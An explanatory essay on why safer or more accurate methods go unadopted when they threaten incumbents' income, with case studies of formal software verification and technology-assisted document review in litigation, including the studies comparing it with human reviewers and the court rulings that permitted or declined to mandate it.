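# Why proven safety and verification methods go unadopted when they threaten incumbents' revenue

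## How a revenue stake can block a better method, and how to tell

People in law, medicine and engineering usually earn their living from one particular way of doing the work. When someone invents a safer, more accurate or more easily checked method, the people best placed to use it are often those whose income depends on the old one. Some adopt it anyway, but others don't for decades, and critics then say that money was the reason. This is hard to prove, because the same people nearly always have other reasons to hesitate, some of them good. Several cases in law and medicine, from software that sorts documents for lawsuits to a machine that sedates patients, have histories long enough to separate these reasons. Artificial intelligence offers two newer cases: marking AI-written text so that others can recognise it, and outside audits of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable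 general-purpose models.

### Validation, approval and use

A validated method is one that someone has compared with current practice on an agreed measure and found at least as good. A method that only equals current practice is still an improvement if it costs less. An incumbent is a firm, profession or body that earns its income from the current way of doing the work. Its revenue stake is the income it would lose if the new method came into wide use. This stake has little to do with the incumbent's size, so a machine that would ruin a small practice may take no income from a large hospital.

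Adoption means routine use in ordinary work. Regulatory approval is different because it gives a device's maker permission to sell it, and hospitals may still decline to buy. Purchases and trials are also poor evidence of adoption, because a firm can run a pilot for a year and then go back to its old habits. In interviews for Stanford Law School's *The Current State & Future Prospects for Legal Tech Adoption*, founders of legal technology companies said they could get a demonstration in front of a law firm's technology officers without much trouble. They struggled to make a sale, and then to get the partners to agree on using the product across the firm.

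### How lost income blocks a method

The simplest mechanism is hourly billing. Suppose a firm bills $300 an hour and spends 1,000 hours on a job. Software that reduces the job to 100 hours cuts the bill from $300,000 to $30,000, and the client keeps the whole saving. The firm gains only if it can fill the 900 freed hours with other paid work or charge another way. Document review for lawsuits, which lawyers have long billed by the hour, fits this description closely.

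A doctor who is paid for each procedure earns more with a tool that makes the procedure faster, because more of them fit into a day, but loses income if a tool lets a nurse do the work or makes the procedure unnecessary. Professionals paid this way may therefore support the first kind of tool and oppose the second.

The Stanford Law School interviews add two obstacles. Lawyers who must record billable hours have little time to learn new tools, and whatever a partnership spends on technology is money the partners would otherwise take home, however the firm bills. One lawyer, Sean Byrne, thought firms need not fear efficiency, since they could charge for the value of the result and earn more per hour than before. He is right in principle, but a firm would then have to show its clients what the result was worth, which hourly billing doesn't require.

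Lost income can also make a firm slower to adopt a better method even when it keeps all the savings. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) compared what a cost-saving invention would earn a monopolist with what it would earn an outsider who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ afterwards, it gains only P′ − P. If the invention is large enough, the outsider, who had no profit to lose, gains all of P′. Economists now call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces its old profit.

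Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a service when the price is p dollars, and the old method costs $60 a unit. A monopolist does best at a price of $80, where it sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $10 a unit, the best price falls to $55, sales rise to 45 units and profit rises to $2,025, a gain of $1,625. If competing firms had instead been selling at cost, $60, an outside inventor could charge them a royalty of $45 a unit. The price would again settle at $55, and the outsider would collect $2,025. An invention that costs $1,800 to develop would therefore be profitable for the outsider but not for the monopolist.

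If a smaller invention cuts the cost only to $40, the outsider can charge no more than $20 a unit, because firms would go back to the old method at any higher fee.

| Cost per unit after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Outsider's gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $500 | $800 | $300 |
| $10 | $1,625 | $2,025 | $400 |

Arrow proved that the pattern is general. The difference between the two gains grows with the size of the invention until it equals the old profit, here $400. The ratio between them shrinks as the invention gets larger, so in relative terms the monopolist's incentive falls furthest behind on minor improvements. Arrow concluded that monopoly power before an invention "acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation".

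Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market. If a rival could bring in the invention, the monopolist would stand to lose its $400 anyway, and the old profit would no longer be a reason to wait. A later paper, *Product Innovation Incentives*, restates the result as one about a secure monopolist and a new process, and shows that the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product. The monopolist also gains in both rows of the table, so the replacement effect can explain why an incumbent will not pay to develop a method, but not why it would refuse a free one. Refusal makes financial sense only where the savings go to somebody else, as under hourly billing, or where the method would let newcomers do the work.

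A few firms may be able to block a better method even when their clients would gain more from it than the firms would lose. Suppose a method would save a million clients $100 a year each and cost five firms $10 million a year each. The clients' total gain would be twice the firms' total loss. But if a campaign to block the method costs $2 million, any one of the firms would come out ahead by paying for it alone, while no client has reason to spend more than $100, and $100 from one client would change nothing. *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), builds a general theory on this asymmetry. Members of a large group get a shared benefit whether or not they helped win it, so rational members leave the effort to others. Olson's later encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008) calculates that each member gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for a group of ten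 identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million.

Doctors and lawyers, though, number in the many thousands, so small group size cannot explain why they organise so well. Olson's answer was that their associations offer things that are hard or impossible to get outside them. Many American states required every practising lawyer to join the state bar. The American Medical Association kept its members in subtler ways. Members of the local medical societies testified for one another in malpractice suits, while non-members paid more for insurance and could be shut out of hospital posts. In one Michigan survey, 89 per cent of doctors received the association's journal, while fewer than 30 per cent read any medical literature besides that journal and those of the state societies. Doctors joined for these services, and the association's political power was a by-product. Olson's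 evidence dates from the middle of the twentieth century and concerns how professions acquire power. Whether a profession used that power against a particular method has to be established case by case.

Professional bodies also often control the approvals a new method needs. State governments let many of them set their own rules and discipline their own members. A profession with that authority can insist that only its members operate a machine, which creates the barrier to entry that Arrow's result depends on. Organisations that write technical or professional standards often draw their staff from the industry concerned because few others know the work. If they write a standard that requires the current technique, a better technique cannot meet it.

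Control of information may matter most because it comes earliest. Testing a new method against current practice requires case files, patient records or access to a company's systems, which incumbents usually hold. An incumbent that will not let anyone measure its error rate can keep a rival method from ever being validated. Customers are badly placed to object. According to the Stanford Law School study, people without legal training cannot judge legal advice, which gives lawyers an incentive to overcharge and to keep things as they are.

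### Reasons that have nothing to do with lost income

An incumbent may reject a new method because it doubts the evidence. The inventor may have run the trial, used easier cases than those that come up in normal use, or measured speed when customers cared about rare disasters. Expense is just as common a reason. A new method requires spending on equipment and training and disrupts existing work, which would deter even a buyer with no revenue stake.

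Professionals may also keep to customary methods because they fear lawsuits. Courts often base the standard of care, the level of care the law requires, on what others in the profession do, so the first people to adopt a new method take a legal risk that the last do not. Some people distrust machines in general and will not forgive a device for an error they would forgive in a colleague. A tool may also be unsuited to the work. Software that performs well on a million emails may not help with forty handwritten contracts.

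Law firms gave several such reasons in the Stanford Law School interviews. They had to create dummy data before they could test anything, to protect clients' secrets, and new products had to connect to rigid older systems. In a 2015 survey by the consultancy Altman Weil, firms' most common reason for not changing more was that clients weren't asking for it. That answer deserves some discount because firms were explaining their own conduct. Companies' in-house legal departments provide better evidence. They don't bill by the hour and, according to the study, were easier to sell to than law firms, which suggests that hourly billing and partnership do hold firms back. But in-house departments hesitated too, because a department that brings in no revenue finds it hard to prove that efficiency pays. Lost income was probably only part of the explanation in law firms.

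A person can also have more than one of these motives at once. A doctor who could lose fees to a machine has more reason than others to look for flaws in it, and those flaws may well be real.

### A test in four questions

Asking incumbents why they resist will not get far, since those who fear for their income and those who doubt the evidence will both talk about the evidence. What they did is more informative. Four questions help to sort the cases:

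1. Did a fair comparison show that the method was at least as good as current practice?
2. Who lost money if the method spread?
3. Did people with no revenue stake adopt it sooner?
4. What happened when payment or rules changed?

If no fair comparison favoured the method, resistance to it needs no special explanation. Finding out who lost money establishes only a motive. It also identifies who stood to gain, especially the client, insurer or public health programme that pays for the work. If that payer would have saved money and still did not insist on the method, this suggests that something besides incumbents' income hindered its adoption.

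Comparing people with and without a revenue stake comes closest to a controlled experiment. For example, researchers can compare salaried doctors with doctors paid by fees, or in-house lawyers with outside firms. If both groups ignored the method equally, lost income is a weak explanation. But the groups may differ in other ways, since salaried doctors may work in public hospitals with less money for equipment.

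A change in payment or rules is usually the best evidence of whether a revenue stake was blocking a method, because the same people, with the same evidence and the same feelings about machines, now face different consequences. But the change can remove other obstacles too. A new fee for using a method makes up for lost income, but it also helps pay for the equipment, so a jump in use afterward could mean that either lost income or equipment cost had been the obstacle. A mandate, a binding rule that requires people to use a method or give a reason for not using it, overrides the revenue stake but also protects users from the charge that they broke with custom.

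### Formal verification: a method that cost too much

Formal verification of software shows what the answers look like when the obstacle is simply expense. It is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. The proof covers every input the specification allows for, whereas testing tries only some. A small program called a proof checker checks each step and rejects any that do not follow. The proof guarantees only what the specification covers.

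The best-known example is seL4, the kernel (core program) of an operating system. When the team proved that the C code matched its detailed design, it found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had turned up in testing, early use or automated code analysis. Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, and the proof alone took about 20. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of C.

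Nearly half of the effort on the seL4 proof went into tools and groundwork that others could reuse, and the team thought a second kernel would need only about 6 person-years of proof. The seL4 group's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) put the cost at under $400 per line of code, excluding those one-off investments, and estimated that this was only two to three times as much as a comparable kernel with no proof. That is tolerable for a small program that rarely changes, but most software changes constantly, and one alteration to less than 5 per cent of seL4's code took about a person-year to prove again. Skills were scarce too. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, notes that most developers have never met the formal logic involved, and that the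 proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

It is hard to find an incumbent whose lost income could explain the neglect. Firms that sell testing and security services have some revenue at stake, but they do not decide how developers write programs, and a developer who could cheaply prove a program correct would lose nothing by doing so. Expense would also explain where the method caught on. According to VentureBeat's *theorem wants to stop ai written bugs before they ship*, it stayed confined to fields such as avionics, nuclear reactor controls and cryptography, where a single failure can cost far more than a proof.

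Formal verification has begun to get less expensive. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring it into ordinary use, partly because a model's mistakes do little harm when a checker rejects bad proofs and the model can try again. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the startup Theorem reported machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They automatically converted existing tests, which run a program on many varied inputs, into specifications. Anthropic's model Claude then proved that the compiled test programs would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. A Russian news article, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds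 of bugs the tests had missed. The proofs do not cover faults that arise when parts of a program run at the same time or when the hardware malfunctions.

Anthropic and Theorem produced the proofs, but this isn't adoption yet, because the libraries' maintainers haven't made proof a routine part of releasing new versions. If cost was the obstacle, they should start doing so as proofs get cheaper. If they still don't once proofs are cheap, the explanation will need revising, and the first alternative to examine would be the labour of writing good specifications.

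## Computer review of legal documents: the evidence and the lawyers' response

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other that bear on the dispute, in a stage called discovery. The side that receives a request must search its files and hand over whatever matches, except privileged material such as confidential advice from its lawyers. A lawyer has to certify that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry, and the rules treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond. A large company may have millions of emails to search. Companies usually narrowed these down with keywords and then paid lawyers to read what was left.

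Technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding, is software that learns from lawyers' decisions on sample documents and ranks or classifies the rest. It reduces the number of documents people have to read, and therefore the hours law firms can bill.

### From the first sample to the stopping point

Lawyers start a TAR review by reading a sample, often several thousand documents, and marking each one relevant or irrelevant. The software uses these decisions to identify words and word combinations that tend to appear in relevant documents, then scores every unread document. Lawyers mark another batch, the software recalculates the scores, and the cycle repeats. Some systems choose the documents with the most uncertain scores for the next batch, because those decisions improve the scoring most. Others choose the documents with the highest scores, so that lawyers reach the relevant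 ones early.

Knowing when to stop is harder. In an experiment published in 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron asked paralegals to search a legal collection by keyword until they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents. When the paralegals believed they had reached that target and stopped, they had found 20 per cent on average. Lawyers who use TAR have better ways to decide. They can continue until new batches contain hardly any relevant documents, or mark the relevant documents in a separate random sample and set the cut-off score to capture a chosen share of them. They should then read a random sample of the rejected documents to see what the software missed.

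Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 10,000 relevant ones, and the software returns 12,000 documents, of which 8,000 are relevant. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80 per cent. Precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 8,000 out of 12,000, or 67 per cent. The other 2,000 relevant documents are among the 88,000 rejects, so a random sample of 2,200 rejects should contain about 50 of them. Lawyers typically aim for recall of 75 to 80 per cent. They could reach 100 per cent recall by handing over the whole collection, but precision would fall to 10 per cent and the other side would receive 90,000 irrelevant documents, some of them confidential.

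### A contest between software and readers

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, set out to refute many lawyers' assumption that nothing could beat a person reading every document. They used records from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsors. Lawyers had written a mock complaint and seven requests for documents, and teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant.

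Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams that took part: H5, a San Francisco company that specialises in legal search, and Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo. Between them, the two teams had completed five of the seven requests. H5's staff read 20,000 documents and built many narrow queries. The Waterloo team first searched by hand, then scored documents with software originally designed to filter spam and marked the highest-scoring ones in turn. It read about 14,400 documents per request, which took around 30 hours, and a person looked at every document before the team submitted it.

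For each request, TREC's organisers had people read a sample of about 7,000 of the 836,165 documents, and Grossman and Cormack calculated how those readers would have done on the whole collection. Most readers for two of the five requests were law students, while professional review companies supplied lawyers for the other three. The software teams could appeal against any of the readers' decisions, and the Topic Authority's ruling was final. Grossman and Cormack used the resulting answers as the standard for scoring both the software and the readers.

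| Subject of the request | Readers | Recall: TAR | Recall: readers | Precision: TAR | Precision: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
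| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from the requests about forecasts and document destruction. On the football request, the software and the readers did equally well.

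A precision of 5 per cent is plausible because so few of the documents were relevant. The Waterloo team's results imply that about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents concerned prepaid deals. Readers who found three quarters of those, but wrongly marked 4 per cent of the rest as relevant, would produce about 1,900 correct finds and 33,000 wrong ones.

Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged 65 per cent of the rejections to be plain mistakes and only 4 per cent to be debatable. In one of the mistakes, an Enron employee had written, "I'll be shredding 'till 11am", and the reviewer decided that it had nothing to do with destroying documents.

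### The critics and their arithmetic

In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues argued that courts and commentators had read far too much into this. Robert Keeling was then a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, Rishi Chhatwal ran electronic discovery at AT&T, and the other two authors worked for Ankura, a consultancy that advises on document analysis. The four wrote that they used TAR in almost all their matters, but they objected to the idea that it could replace lawyers.

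Their best point is that people on the software teams removed many of the software's mistakes before submitting results. The 2011 figures therefore describe software and people working together, and nobody can tell how much of the precision came from each. They also objected to the choice of teams. Across all 24 sets of results from the eleven teams, average recall was 41.4 per cent, compared with the readers' 59.3 per cent. The teams' average covers seven requests and the readers' covers five. On those same five requests, the teams' 17 sets of results still averaged only about 49 per cent recall, with 56 per cent precision. Typical users of the software in 2009 were more precise than the readers but missed more relevant documents.

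The complaint about students is weaker, because although they had the lowest precision, the professionals had the lowest recall. Keeling and colleagues also cite the information scientist William Webber, who found that the students' precision on prepaid deals rose from 5 to 41 per cent if he counted only the sampled documents. But relevant documents were much more common in the sample than in the collection, so the higher figure overstates the students' precision.

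The appeals raise a more serious doubt. Only the software teams could appeal, the Topic Authorities knew this, and the teams won 89.7 per cent of the time. On four requests, the best teams' estimated recall rose from below 20 per cent before the appeals to about 80 per cent afterwards. This could mean that the Topic Authorities favoured the teams. It could also result from ordinary mistakes by the readers, because a few wrongly marked documents in a sample can represent thousands in the collection that the software then appears to have missed.

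In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), Cormack and Grossman tested the second explanation on 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. One expert, the Virginia state archivist Roger Christman, had sorted them all as part of his job. Cormack and Grossman simulated a TAR review trained on his original decisions. More than two years after his first reading, Christman judged a sample again without seeing his earlier answers, and later resolved the cases where his two judgments differed. Over three sorting tasks, TAR with a second check averaged 93 per cent recall against 95 per cent for his full reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TAR's precision was higher, at 88 per cent against 83.

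The amount of reading TAR saved varied widely. Finding emails about a shooting at Virginia Tech required reviewing 40,522 documents instead of 401,960. Finding archival records required reviewing 332,410 instead of 381,819, because Christman had classified 38 per cent of those emails as archival records and a person still had to review them. The test avoids the objections about students and biased judges, but it was a simulation, and the researchers behind it had invented the method and registered its name, Continuous Active Learning, as a trademark.

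Keeling and colleagues offered their own experiment, from a real case with more than 10 million documents. They set the software to reach 75 per cent recall and had lawyers read the documents it returned. They reported that this reading raised precision from 80.69 to 96.4 per cent and lowered recall by only 2.67 points. Grossman and Cormack replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* (2021), which borrowed its title from the critique. They showed that the 96.4 per cent figure was wrong and estimated the true figure at 89.31 per cent. They added that software followed by human reading is a form of TAR, so the experiment could not show that people outperform TAR.

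Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) replied under the old title, *Humans Against the Machines*, and admitted the error. Their corrected figures show precision rising from 77.84 to 85.98 per cent and recall falling from 75 to 71.57 per cent. Based on the proportions in their sample, the lawyers removed roughly 330,000 irrelevant documents and 120,000 relevant ones. They pointed out that recall for everything the other side finally received was about 92.7 per cent, which they attributed mainly to a rule that emails and attachments be handed over together.

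Whether the extra reading was worthwhile depends on what the client fears. A client with trade secrets in its files may be willing to pay to keep irrelevant documents away from an opponent, while the opponent would rather receive the missing 120,000 documents. Both sides in this exchange had a financial interest, since Sidley Austin earned money from reviews and Grossman ran a firm that advised on electronic discovery. But AT&T's lawyer also wanted people to check the software's work, even though AT&T pays for reviews.

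The evidence supports calling TAR a validated method, at least compared with reading every document, when skilled people run it and check the results. The usual practice, however, was to search by keyword and then read the results, and Keeling and colleagues knew of no study that compared TAR with this practice. The paralegals' searches found 20 per cent of the relevant documents, which gives little reason to think keyword searching would have done better than TAR.

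### Who earned money from review

*Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND study by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, examined what companies spent on discovery. Eight companies supplied usable figures for 57 cases. In a typical case, review accounted for about 73 per cent of the cost of producing documents, processing for 19 per cent and collection for 8 per cent. Outside law firms received about 70 per cent of the money, other suppliers 26 per cent and the companies' own departments 4 per cent. Outside law firms were the main recipients of review spending in 45 of the 49 cases with figures. The companies were all very large and had volunteered, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

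Only software that read documents in place of people could cut the cost of review by much, because hiring cheaper reviewers or having them read faster would save little more. RAND thought that rates for temporary lawyers in the United States had probably reached their floor, and that even 100 documents an hour was an optimistic speed. That pace leaves 36 seconds for each document, enough for a trained speed reader to skim about a page and a half with half the usual comprehension.

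In a hypothetical case with a million documents, reviewers who read 50 an hour would need 20,000 hours, costing the client $2 million at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. RAND cites an estimate by Equivio, a software company, that predictive coding would have saved about 80 per cent of the lawyers' hours on one set of documents. The same saving here would cut 16,000 hours and $1.6 million in fees. If the software cost $200,000, the client would save a net $1.4 million.

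The law firm's loss depends on who does the reading. A firm that uses its own junior lawyers loses the whole $1.6 million unless it finds them other paid work. If it hires temporary lawyers at $60 an hour and bills them at $100, it loses its $640,000 margin. If the client has already hired a specialist company for the first reading, the firm loses almost nothing. Several of the companies RAND studied were moving work in this direction, so the revenue law firms stood to lose was shrinking before TAR arrived.

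The temporary lawyers stood to lose the most and had no say. According to Keeling and colleagues, The Posse List, a clearing house for such work, had more than 14,000 lawyers looking for jobs and later acknowledged that demand for large numbers of them had dwindled as the technology improved.

### Lost fees or fear of a mistake

None of the eight companies RAND studied used predictive coding for review. At the end of 2011, RAND could find no publicised case of anyone using it in which the parties and court were named. Pace and Zakaras thought law firms might resist because they "would stand to lose a historical revenue stream". But they called the lack of guidance from judges perhaps the most important barrier, since no court had clearly approved or rejected the method.

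The timing supports their view. Grossman and Cormack published in 2011, when few other comparisons existed, so a lawyer who held back that year was hardly ignoring settled evidence. Lawyers also worried that the software might not recognise privileged documents, handle highly technical ones or find the single email that could decide a case. Keeling and colleagues still argued in 2020 that the software could not reliably find the documents that lawyers go on to use at trial.

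A court may punish a client whose law firm hands over too few documents, but if the firm hands over too many, the client may lose the right to keep privileged ones secret. Grossman and Cormack mention a 2010 insurance case in which a federal court, considering whether a company had lost this right, counted its over-production of more than 30 per cent against it. A law firm that tried TAR would have taken some of the blame for either mistake, while its client kept the savings.

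The companies' own legal departments are a useful comparison because they paid the bills and had no fees to lose. If law firms' income had been the main obstacle, these departments should have pushed TAR through. They were willing to take work away from law firms. They sent first readings to cheaper suppliers, and two of the eight were installing tools to collect documents automatically. But they didn't let software decide what was relevant, a step no judge had approved. This suggests that legal risk held them back more than anyone's revenue did.

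The comparison is imperfect. In-house departments relied on outside lawyers, who did have fees at stake, to conduct the case and to tell them what a court would accept. A cautious opinion from a law firm could protect both the client and the firm's income. The Stanford Law School interviews also suggest that hourly billing had some effect.

The cost of setting up TAR explains why it was not used in small cases. In the review that Keeling and colleagues described, lawyers marked 9,359 documents to train the software and another 1,596 to test it. Those 10,955 documents are a trivial share of 10 million, but in a case with 12,000, lawyers would have to review nearly all the documents themselves anyway. RAND recommended the method only for productions at least as large as the ones it had studied, where the savings would have far exceeded the setup cost.

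After a federal court first approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in 2012, law firms began to use it while still billing by the hour. By 2020, Keeling and colleagues reported, many firms used predictive coding for large reviews. The prospect of lost income would not, on its own, have led firms to adopt the software, but it may have influenced how they used it. Keeling and his colleagues recommended as a model an experiment in which lawyers read the documents that the software returned. By their estimates, that was about 3.3 million documents, or 66,000 hours of work at 50 documents an hour.

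### Generative AI and current use

Law firms can now also consider generative AI tools, which don't need thousands of marked examples. Lawyers give the tool written instructions like those they would give human reviewers, and it applies them to each document. *Beyond the Bar* describes the first study of this approach in a live legal matter. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4.

Keeling, by now co-managing partner of the law firm Redgrave, led a larger comparison in 2026. He had begun "very skeptical" that generative AI could judge relevance, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. The Redgrave team used about 45,000 public documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt and a difficult legal test of relevance. One lawyer worked with aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity, while 24 reviewers worked with Relativity's older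 TAR software. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, reported these figures on Relativity's website:

| | Generative AI | TAR with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Lawyers' hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The 98 per cent saving is overstated if lawyers still check the documents the AI tool selects. About 7 per cent of the documents in the expert's sample were relevant, so a tool with these scores would flag roughly 10,000 of the 45,000. Reading those at 50 an hour would add 200 hours and reduce the saving to about 80 per cent. Anyone who bills by the hour for reading documents would still lose most of that income.

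In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron pointed out that a routine quality check overstated how much relevant material the 24 reviewers using the older software had found. The check, which sampled the documents they had set aside, put the figure at 100 per cent, while a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64 per cent. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the software treated that decision as correct, and the check could not detect the error. Lawyers therefore had some reason to be uneasy about the accuracy figures for TAR. The reference standard was also shaky, because it rested on one expert, who changed his mind about 10 of the 151 documents he reconsidered after seeing the AI tool's reasoning.

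Recent surveys mostly ask about generative AI. The largest, by eDiscovery Today, a trade blog that carries advertising from software companies, had 559 respondents from law firms, software and service providers, consultancies, companies and government. One of its thirteen questions came from a sponsor (EDRM, *Sixth Annual eDiscovery Today State of the Industry Report Survey Results*, 2026). In the survey, 66.2 per cent of respondents said they applied generative AI to document review (eDiscovery Today, *eDiscovery 2026*, 2026), but only 17.7 per cent used generative AI in all or most of their cases (Fong, *A Reflection on eDiscovery Today’s 2026 State of the Industry Report*, 2026, written for the software vendor Nextpoint). The lower figure is a better measure of adoption, but even that may be too high for lawyers in general, since people who follow a technology blog are likely to be keener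 on technology than most.

*From deployment to discipline* reports a smaller survey by the trade publisher ComplexDiscovery, covering the first half of 2026. Of its 49 respondents, 34 (69 per cent) said their organisations were integrating and deploying generative AI. About a third of the 49 worked for software and service providers, and ComplexDiscovery warns that the sample does not represent the industry. Even organisations that have deployed generative AI may not use it to review documents.

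Figures for the older kind of TAR are harder to find. eDiscovery Today also tracks predictive coding, but publishes those results only in its full report for subscribers. The best public evidence of routine use is practitioners' accounts, such as Keeling's in 2020.

Fong lists the main obstacles to generative AI that respondents named: cultural resistance, poor understanding of how it works, worries about accuracy and invented answers, and doubts about defending its use in court with so little case law. Lost fees are not on the list, though few people would admit that fees were a reason. RAND had already ranked the shortage of case law above lost revenue as an obstacle in 2012.

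## How judges and court rules opened the way for computer document review

Case law on TAR was scarce until February 2012, when it began to grow. Courts have since intervened in three ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. They may allow a party to use TAR while leaving others free to ignore it, require lawyers to consider TAR and give the court a reason if they decide against it, or order its use. American judges have rarely gone beyond permission, but since 2019 England has required lawyers to explain a decision not to use TAR.

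### The first approval

In October 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote in a legal magazine that many lawyers and clients seemed to be waiting for a court to approve predictive coding. Four months later he approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL wanted to use software to sort about three million emails.

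The women's lawyers had already accepted the software and were arguing about how MSL would use it. Peck stressed this in a footnote because blogs had reported that the court forced predictive coding on the parties. Besides their agreement, he relied on the number of emails, the need to keep costs proportionate, the openness of MSL's plan, and evidence that the software did better than keyword searches or reading everything. That evidence included Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison.

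Under the plan, MSL's senior lawyers would mark a random sample of 2,399 emails, along with documents that both sides' keywords had turned up, and train the software on them. Seven more rounds of at least 500 documents each would follow. The lawyers would then check 2,399 of the documents the software had rejected. At every stage, MSL would show the women's lawyers the documents it had marked, including the irrelevant ones, and withhold only those that were privileged.

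Peck let MSL use the software but refused its request to stop after the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which would have cost $200,000 to review at $5 each. He replied that nobody could choose a stopping point until the results showed how many important documents would be left behind, so MSL could not fix its budget in advance.

The women's lawyers objected that no one could certify such a production as complete. Peck answered that the rules did not require a complete response to document requests, and that no lawyer could honestly promise one for three million emails under any method. The women's lawyers also argued that the software should have to pass the test federal courts apply to scientific expert testimony. Peck wrote that the test governs evidence at trial, and that each email would be admissible or not on its own merits, however MSL had found it. His ruling on this point spared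 lawyers the expense of defending the science behind the software in every case. A district judge upheld his rulings in April 2012.

### Settled law, with conditions

Other American courts soon followed. In 2014 the Internal Revenue Service told the US Tax Court that TAR was an "unproven technology", but the court disagreed and let the other side use it. In March 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (2015) that it was now "black letter law" that courts would permit TAR when the party producing the documents wanted to use it. He added that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or human reading, because lawyers would then avoid it for fear of spending more on arguments about the software than it saved.

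An earlier agreement could still prevent a party from using technology-assisted review (TAR). In a 2014 Nevada case, an insurer had agreed to search by keyword and have people read the results, but later wanted to use TAR on those results instead. The judge thought TAR far more accurate than either keywords or human review but held the insurer to its agreement. The same year, a Tennessee judge let the tyre company Bridgestone make a similar switch and expected full openness in return.

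Courts abroad reached much the same position. The Irish High Court allowed TAR in *IBRC v. Quinn* in 2015 over the other side's objections, and an appeal court upheld the decision. According to McCann FitzGerald's *UK Computer Assisted Review Decision likely to Influence Irish Courts*, a party that uses TAR in Ireland must still swear an affidavit under the ordinary discovery rules. In England, the High Court approved TAR in *Pyrrho v. MWB Property* in early 2016 with both sides' consent, and in *Brown v. BCA Trading* later that year without one side's consent. Mr Justice Knowles then held that parties no longer needed approval in advance, because they had taken up TAR so quickly that it was no longer novel, according to Clifford Chance's *Disclosure, technology assisted review and the courts* (2018).

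An English party that didn't tell its opponents about its review software could still be ordered to search documents manually. In *Triumph Controls v. Primus* (2018), the claimants had promised to read every document that matched the agreed keywords, but left 220,000 unread because a computer review had indicated that only 0.38 per cent, or about 840, would be relevant. The other side had no say in the review and received no useful details of how it worked, and it was unclear whether a senior lawyer had overseen it. The judge found the review neither transparent nor independently verifiable and ordered a manual search of a 25 per cent sample, as Mondaq's *Judge criticises unilateral decisions taken by a party during the disclosure process* reports. That meant reading about 55,000 documents. The claimants might have avoided this by telling their opponents about the software at the start. HSF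 Kramer's *Manual disclosure review ordered due to concerns over party's computer assisted review* (2018) presents the ruling as a sign that courts will look closely at how a party set up its software.

### Forcing an unwilling party

All these rulings concerned parties that wanted to use TAR. Courts were much less willing to impose it. In two early American cases, judges refused plaintiffs' requests to make defendants use TAR, but each defendant had already spent more than a million dollars on its own searches. Peck wondered what a court would do if the question came up before anyone had spent money.

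In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck considered whether to force a party to use technology-assisted review (TAR). Pauline Hyles, who worked for the city's finance department, claimed that it had demoted her because of her race. Her lawyers asked Peck to make the City use TAR instead of keywords. The City objected to the cost and doubted that the two sides could agree on the documents that would train the software. Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper and better, and he would have liked the City to use it, but he refused to order it. He relied on a principle from the Sedona Conference, an influential legal research group, that the party producing documents is best placed to choose how to search for them. The law required only a reasonable search, not the best one available, though the City might have to search again if its results proved deficient.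 Peck wrote that refusing to use TAR might become unreasonable once its use was widespread enough, but that this had not happened yet.

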